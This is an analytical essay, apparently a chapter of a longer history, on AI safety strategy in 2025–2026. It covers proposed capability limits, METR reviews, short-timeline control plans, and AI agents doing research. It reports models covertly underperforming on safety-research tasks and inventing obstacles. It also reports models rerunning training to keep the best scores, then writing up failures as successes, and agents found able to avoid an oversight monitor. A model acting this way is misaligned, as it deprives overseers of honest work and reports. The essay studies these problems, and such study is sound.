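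On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become and prove that their safeguards are adequate before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In his 2015 email, Altman had taken it for granted that nobody could stop AI. A shared limit would have the same attraction as the common rule in Gan's model, since no company would fall behind the others by following it.

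It needs a measure that all the companies accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it has fallen fairly smoothly as developers have made models larger, so a series of limits on it would look clear and gradual.

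Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its AI became more dangerous.

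These objections are persuasive, and they came with data that a company trying to block the proposal would not have needed to share. Dario Amodei also published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), listed five things that AI legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic had already taken alone. So the leaders of two of the four companies were publicly asking for rules to slow them down. But they had not yet agreed on what to measure, and a limit that bound only those two companies would leave Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers free to overtake them.

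By then, some of the companies' own staff had lost faith in them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported his resignation and a surge in public attention to the danger afterwards. It also quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there. He personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

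On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Anthropic was founded on the opposite reasoning. If careful people make a company safer from the inside, their departure leaves it to colleagues who worry less, but if competition decides what the company does and they mostly lend it skill and respectability, they would do more good elsewhere. The broken promises of the past decade support Bengio's advice. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports staying, since someone had to run those tests and insist that the company act on the results.

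Later that month METR published an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misaligned goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and only secondarily because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk.

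That finding matters to the argument that careful people should build AGI first, which assumed their AI would be safer than a rival's of equal ability. METR's review does not compare Anthropic with its rivals, so Anthropic may still have this advantage. But protection that comes from a model's limits disappears as the model improves, and Anthropic's business is improving its models. The Institute's limits once protected people in the same way, because it did not know how to build what it wanted, but Anthropic has both the knowledge and the money.

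## 2025–2026: Choosing a small team's work when few years may remain

A small team in 2026 has a fraction of Anthropic's knowledge and almost none of its money. It is very unlikely to build the first AGI, so it has to find work that helps or stops whoever does. The team should consider how many years it has left when choosing that work.

### Weighing projects by date

Since nobody knows when unfriendly AI might arrive, a team can estimate how much a project would help at each possible date, then weight each estimate by how likely that date is. Suppose the team can choose between a quick project, such as a better test for deceptive AIs, and a slow one, such as a theory of how an AI's goals form. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each project would take off the chance of catastrophe.

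| When AGI arrives | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 1 | 0 |
| In 3 to 10 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later | 0.2 | 4 |

If the chances of the three cases are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the quick project is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.69 points. The slow one is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.95, so the team should choose it even though it has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. But if the chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the quick project is worth more, at 0.77 points to the slow one's 0.55.

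Both projects help equally in the middle case, so it doesn't affect the choice. The slow project is better whenever the chance that AGI takes more than ten years is at least 26 per cent of the chance that it arrives within three. Informed people disagree about these chances by much more than the ten-point change that reversed the result, so the team can't choose between the projects by forecasting alone.

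The team may be able to do both projects. Suppose the quick one takes a year, and starting the slow one a year late reduces its benefit from 0.5 to 0.4 in the middle case and from 4 to 3.6 in the last. Doing the quick project first and then the slow one is worth 1.53 points with the first set of chances and 1.25 with the second, more than either project alone. This works only if the same people are good at both. It works less well for research made up of long sequential steps, where every year of delay matters.

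A project's value also depends on what others are doing. If ten groups are already writing tests for deception, an eleventh will probably add much less than the first did. The field should therefore do some work of each kind, even if everyone agrees on when unfriendly AI is likely to arrive.

### Plans for a three-year deadline

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, imagined a company that expected to have AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice as long as it never had to wait more than three months. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. His median forecast was that an AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He thought that people with longer forecasts should still consider this at least 10 per cent likely, and that somebody therefore needed a plan.

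His plan set two minimum goals for the company. The first was to protect its model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy, against most attacks by the most capable governments. One reader replied that Google's own safety framework implied that its security was at least two levels below this. The second goal was to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not scheming successfully, which means pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. If the company achieved both, that AI might do a century of human safety research in less than a year, and the company could use the results to make its next AI safe.

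Hobbhahn thought the most urgent task was to keep AIs reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect their real reasons for acting. To achieve this, he would accept AIs that cost twice as much to run in ordinary uses and up to five times as much in dangerous ones. Automatic monitors that checked the AI's reasoning and actions would then be the main defence. If AIs stopped reasoning readably, companies would have to rely mainly on "control", which means assuming that an AI is scheming and restricting its work so that it can't do much harm. He also wanted far better tests and a much better understanding of when AIs scheme. He ranked work on fundamental problems lower because he thought it too risky to depend on with so little time.

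He pointed out some of the plan's faults himself. A company that won't wait more than three months may also refuse to pay for readable reasoning. He was also combining several defences without evidence that they fail in different situations, so all of them might miss the same dangerous actions.

Readers had other objections:

- The plan assumes that governments won't react in time, so it leaves out work that would make them more likely to act, such as briefing officials and drafting emergency plans.
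- It says little about giving an AI good goals. Control works only until it fails, and a company in a race might keep using an AI that was obviously scheming.
- It ends with the first trustworthy AGI and doesn't explain what happens when somebody steals or copies it.
- Ideas for better algorithms leak more easily than weights do. One reader was about 80 per cent confident that such ideas would drive progress, in which case guarding a few companies would not be enough.

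Another reader liked the plan but thought Hobbhahn exaggerated the danger of leaving any part out. The reader argued that readable reasoning and good monitors would very likely be enough to catch the first such AI if it was scheming. Hobbhahn conceded that he should have said only that leaving parts out was riskier than he would accept.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) gives a plan for an imaginary company called Magma, which is within a few months of the leading developers and cares only about preventing AIs, or a few people using them, from seizing power. Clymer saw three ways Magma's influence might end. It might build AIs that could take over its research and do the rest of the job at least as well as its staff. The leading developers might agree to a pause of more than four months, which he preferred. Or Magma might choose what he called self-destruction, slowing down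 alone, letting others overtake it, and putting its resources into safety and warning people.

Clymer's order of steps looks reckless, as he admitted. He proposed that Magma advance at nearly full speed until AI makes software research about three times as fast, with safety work slowing it by no more than about 5 per cent. He argued that AIs would pose little extreme risk before then, that rivals would ignore a slowdown, and that a lead would bring Magma money, influence and better AIs to study.

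Magma should spend most of its safety budget preparing for the dangerous period by warning people, getting ready to use AIs for safety research, and developing security that could withstand attacks by governments. If AI help made safety research ten times as fast, eight months of it would equal more than six years of ordinary work, so Magma should learn in advance how to tell whether an AI's research is any good.

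Clymer proposed that once AI had made software research three times as fast, Magma should choose a joint pause if one was at all plausible. Otherwise, it should stay in the race if it was level with the leaders and self-destruct if it was about to fall behind. Clymer was tentative about the last two rules. Under them, Magma would have to become cautious just when competition was fiercest, and Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause under much less pressure.

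One reader realized they held two incompatible beliefs, that Magma should shut down even if it wasn't leading and that everyone would ignore it if it did. The reader gave perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the other important developers would listen if the leader shut down and explained why. Another replied that if Magma was going to sacrifice itself, it could do more good by spending its remaining assets on safety than by shutting down.

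Clymer wrote that his plan didn't directly apply to non-profits or outside researchers. But he favoured work that other companies could also use, and much of that work can be done outside a company. A small team could develop a method for judging an AI's safety research and give it to every developer, though somebody inside each company would still have to adopt it.

### Can AI agents replace the missing staff?

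Both plans rely on AIs to do much of the safety research. If AIs can do that for a company, they might also do it for ten people with a modest budget.

The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but mathematicians expected to need years to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, finished the Lean version in 11 days by giving occasional instructions to dozens of AI agents. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems.

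The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which, so that each agent can see what to prove next and reuse what others have proved. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, credits four people with building the platform. One researcher directed the agents, but he depended on a good deal of earlier human work.

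A small organization could afford this. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or pieces of words, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to produce a checked proof of another well-known theorem in three days. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes spending $20,000 on 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could build the Linux operating system.

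In these projects, unlike in most safety research, the agents could find out that they were wrong without asking anyone, because Lean rejects a false step and a broken compiler fails to build Linux. AI can also find new proofs when it can check its work this way. According to Anthropic, Claude has written Lean versions of many of its recent results while still working out the proofs, and seems to use them to check its ideas.

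Such agents might have saved MIRI years if they had been available in 2013, when it chose to work on precise mathematical problems. But Wei Dai's objection that a team can prove the wrong thing would still apply. Peng could compare his theorem with a standard statement of Fermat's, but no one has a standard statement of what it means for an AI to be friendly.

AI did much worse when it had to judge its own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips. Adjusted for how slowly it ran, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Sol seems to have got there by copying older work. Fable's method did not help.

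Both models wrote up their work as a success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Sol's report didn't mention the repeats. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably learned of the human method in training, also failed to match it. This was one task, and Owen and Bye expected later models to improve, but they concluded that a person still had to check every result.

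That is a serious problem for a small team, because checking research takes much the same skill as doing it. A team of three with a hundred agents may produce a hundred papers a month but be able to trust only the few it has time to check. Epoch AI, itself a fairly small organization, also tried six models on its own everyday work. *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

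An AI may also hold back on safety work in particular. OpenAI (2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. When they then gave it matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items if they called the work capabilities research and about 10 per cent if they called it safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thought that open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But the model didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

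This is close to what Hobbhahn most wanted to prevent. On those tasks, a safety team would have got less than two-thirds as much work from the same AI as a capabilities team. The safety team might also have blamed its own ideas for the poor results and dropped them. It could partly protect itself by giving the AI the same task under different descriptions, as OpenAI did, and comparing the results. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so an outside group using the model through an ordinary subscription has little hope of fixing it.

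### Why rivals gain more

AI agents would help a small team catch up only if they helped larger projects less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that this figure is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

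Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what doubled progress would imply for the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. AI assistance mainly speeds up the search for methods, so to double the overall pace, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. In her simple model, researchers find methods at a rate proportional to

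√(*L* × *C*),

where *L* is their labour and *C* is the computing power they have for experiments. If *C* doesn't change, making that rate two to three times as high takes four to nine times as much labour. She raised the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a speed-up of about 12.

By the same formula, a small team wouldn't catch up. Suppose a company has 100 times the team's labour and 100 times its computing power, so that it finds methods 100 times as fast. If AI multiplies everyone's labour by ten, the team and the company both work √10 (about 3.2) times as fast, and the company keeps its hundredfold lead. In reality the lead would probably grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that companies have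 stronger models they haven't released and guessed that they run their AIs with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do.

A small team gets the full tenfold benefit only in work that needs hardly any experiments, such as mathematics or drafting a treaty, and only if AI is as good at that work as it is at programming. AI labour makes a small team far more productive than it was in 2010, but not a better candidate to build the first AGI.

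METR's estimate also affects Clymer's plan. He had guessed that when AI made software research three times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate is higher than that, even if only 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI. Clymer thought advancing at full speed was reasonable up to a certain point, and by his rule Anthropic has probably passed it. His first choice after that point was a joint pause, and the shared limits that company leaders proposed in late 2026 are a step towards one.

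A team that takes METR's estimate seriously should also move some probability towards the early dates. In the example of the quick and slow projects, moving ten percentage points was enough to change which project was better. But METR measured tasks with clear answers, and Epoch's models failed at a task without a clear answer, so this evidence doesn't justify dropping every slow project.

### Evaluators inside the companies

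A few dozen people can influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars if it lets them see what it is doing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it reserved the right to redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

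Their best result so far took three weeks and two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety group that developed much of the work on control. The two tested the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning. It now monitors all such training for its most capable models. Eighteen months before the test, Hobbhahn had published a post asking every company to set up a full team for monitors, but the post alone had evidently not been enough.

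Evaluators can also judge a company's own claims. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a flawed survey of how people used the model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

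Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it based this on expectations for future models. METR may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had already told investors that it might meet the threshold soon.

This work depends on the companies' permission. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The study lasted eleven weeks and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a good reason under the principle of differential progress, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as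 the Institute's donors once had to trust Yudkowsky's.

For this approach to succeed, evaluators need access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes a report, the freedom to publish bad news, and staff who can resist much higher salaries at the companies they examine. They also need someone with the power to act on their findings. Bank examiners have regulators to do this, but METR has to rely mainly on its reputation. If METR reports a serious danger and the company carries on, METR's involvement may only make the company look more responsible than it is.

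### The Institute's campaign for a halt

MIRI doesn't expect better evaluation to be enough. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book for the general public. They argue that developers grow an AI through training and can't choose its goals precisely, so a superhuman AI would end up with goals that people didn't intend. It would also have a reason to stop people from interfering, and the ability to do so. Since developers can't safely test their methods in that situation, they would have to succeed on the first real attempt.

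Critics, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, replied that AI might improve gradually enough for people to learn from weaker systems and use them for safety research. This continues the old argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about sudden jumps. Hobbhahn's and Clymer's plans both depend on the critics being at least partly right. METR's finding fits neither side's view neatly, because progress has been gradual enough for outsiders to measure but is getting faster, which leaves less time to learn from each model.

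The book calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that nobody should have more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. In 2022 Yudkowsky had asked Andrew Critch what would happen to countries that refused to cooperate. Yudkowsky's own answer is that if a country won't shut down a data centre, other countries must be willing to destroy it as a last resort.

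MIRI's governance researchers turned the idea into a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Members would track chips and inspect how their owners used them. The draft would also restrict research, because a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If better methods cut the computing an AI needs by two-thirds every year, after four years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took about 8 × 10²⁵.

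The researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for this. MIRI has kept trying to create it. For example, Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, argued for an agreement in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

A movement that takes decades to build will be too late if AGI is three years away, but governments sometimes change course within weeks. One of Hobbhahn's readers gave the example of the Patriot Act, which the United States passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A small group can't cause such a shift, but it can have a workable text ready if one comes. Drafting costs little and needs no advanced chips, so it is worth doing even if the chance of a shift is only a few per cent.

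Besides a good draft, the campaign needs the United States and China both to want an agreement and to be able to catch each other cheating. They also have to act before a dangerous AI can run on hardware too small to track. MIRI's researchers can work on detection, but they control very little of the rest.

### Theory for a longer future

Research on the basic theory of minds and goals looks like the worst choice if AGI is close. One of Hobbhahn's readers remarked that people who do this research usually have no plan for short timelines because they assume that everyone dies in that case. It makes sense for them to work on the cases where theory can matter, as the slow project did in the example.

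Those cases become more likely if somebody else's campaign succeeds. Suppose the chances of early, middling and late AGI are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a treaty lowers the chance of early AGI to 0.5 and raises the chance of late AGI to 0.2. The slow project's value then rises from 0.55 to 0.95 points, while the quick project's falls from 0.77 to 0.69. A halt gives people time to find a safe way to build AI, but if all the theorists have moved to quicker work, nobody will be trained to do that research when the halt starts.

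Theory might also be useful within a few years if AIs can carry it forward. Hobbhahn wondered whether researchers should stop running most of their own experiments and write a hundred project proposals for AIs to carry out later. He had not thought this through and suspected there were strong arguments against it. Writing proposals would suit a small team, since a good one takes insight and hardly any computing power. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that agents could do much of the work once somebody has stated a problem exactly.

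But the field has lacked exact statements since the Institute chose mathematics in 2013, and AIs have not yet shown that they can supply them. A team working on theory needs patient donors and members who can tell a real advance from a merely persuasive one without a computer to check it. It also needs results that apply to neural networks, or enough time for developers to switch to something else. The Institute's earlier theorems met neither condition, and a new team would have to explain early why its own would do better.
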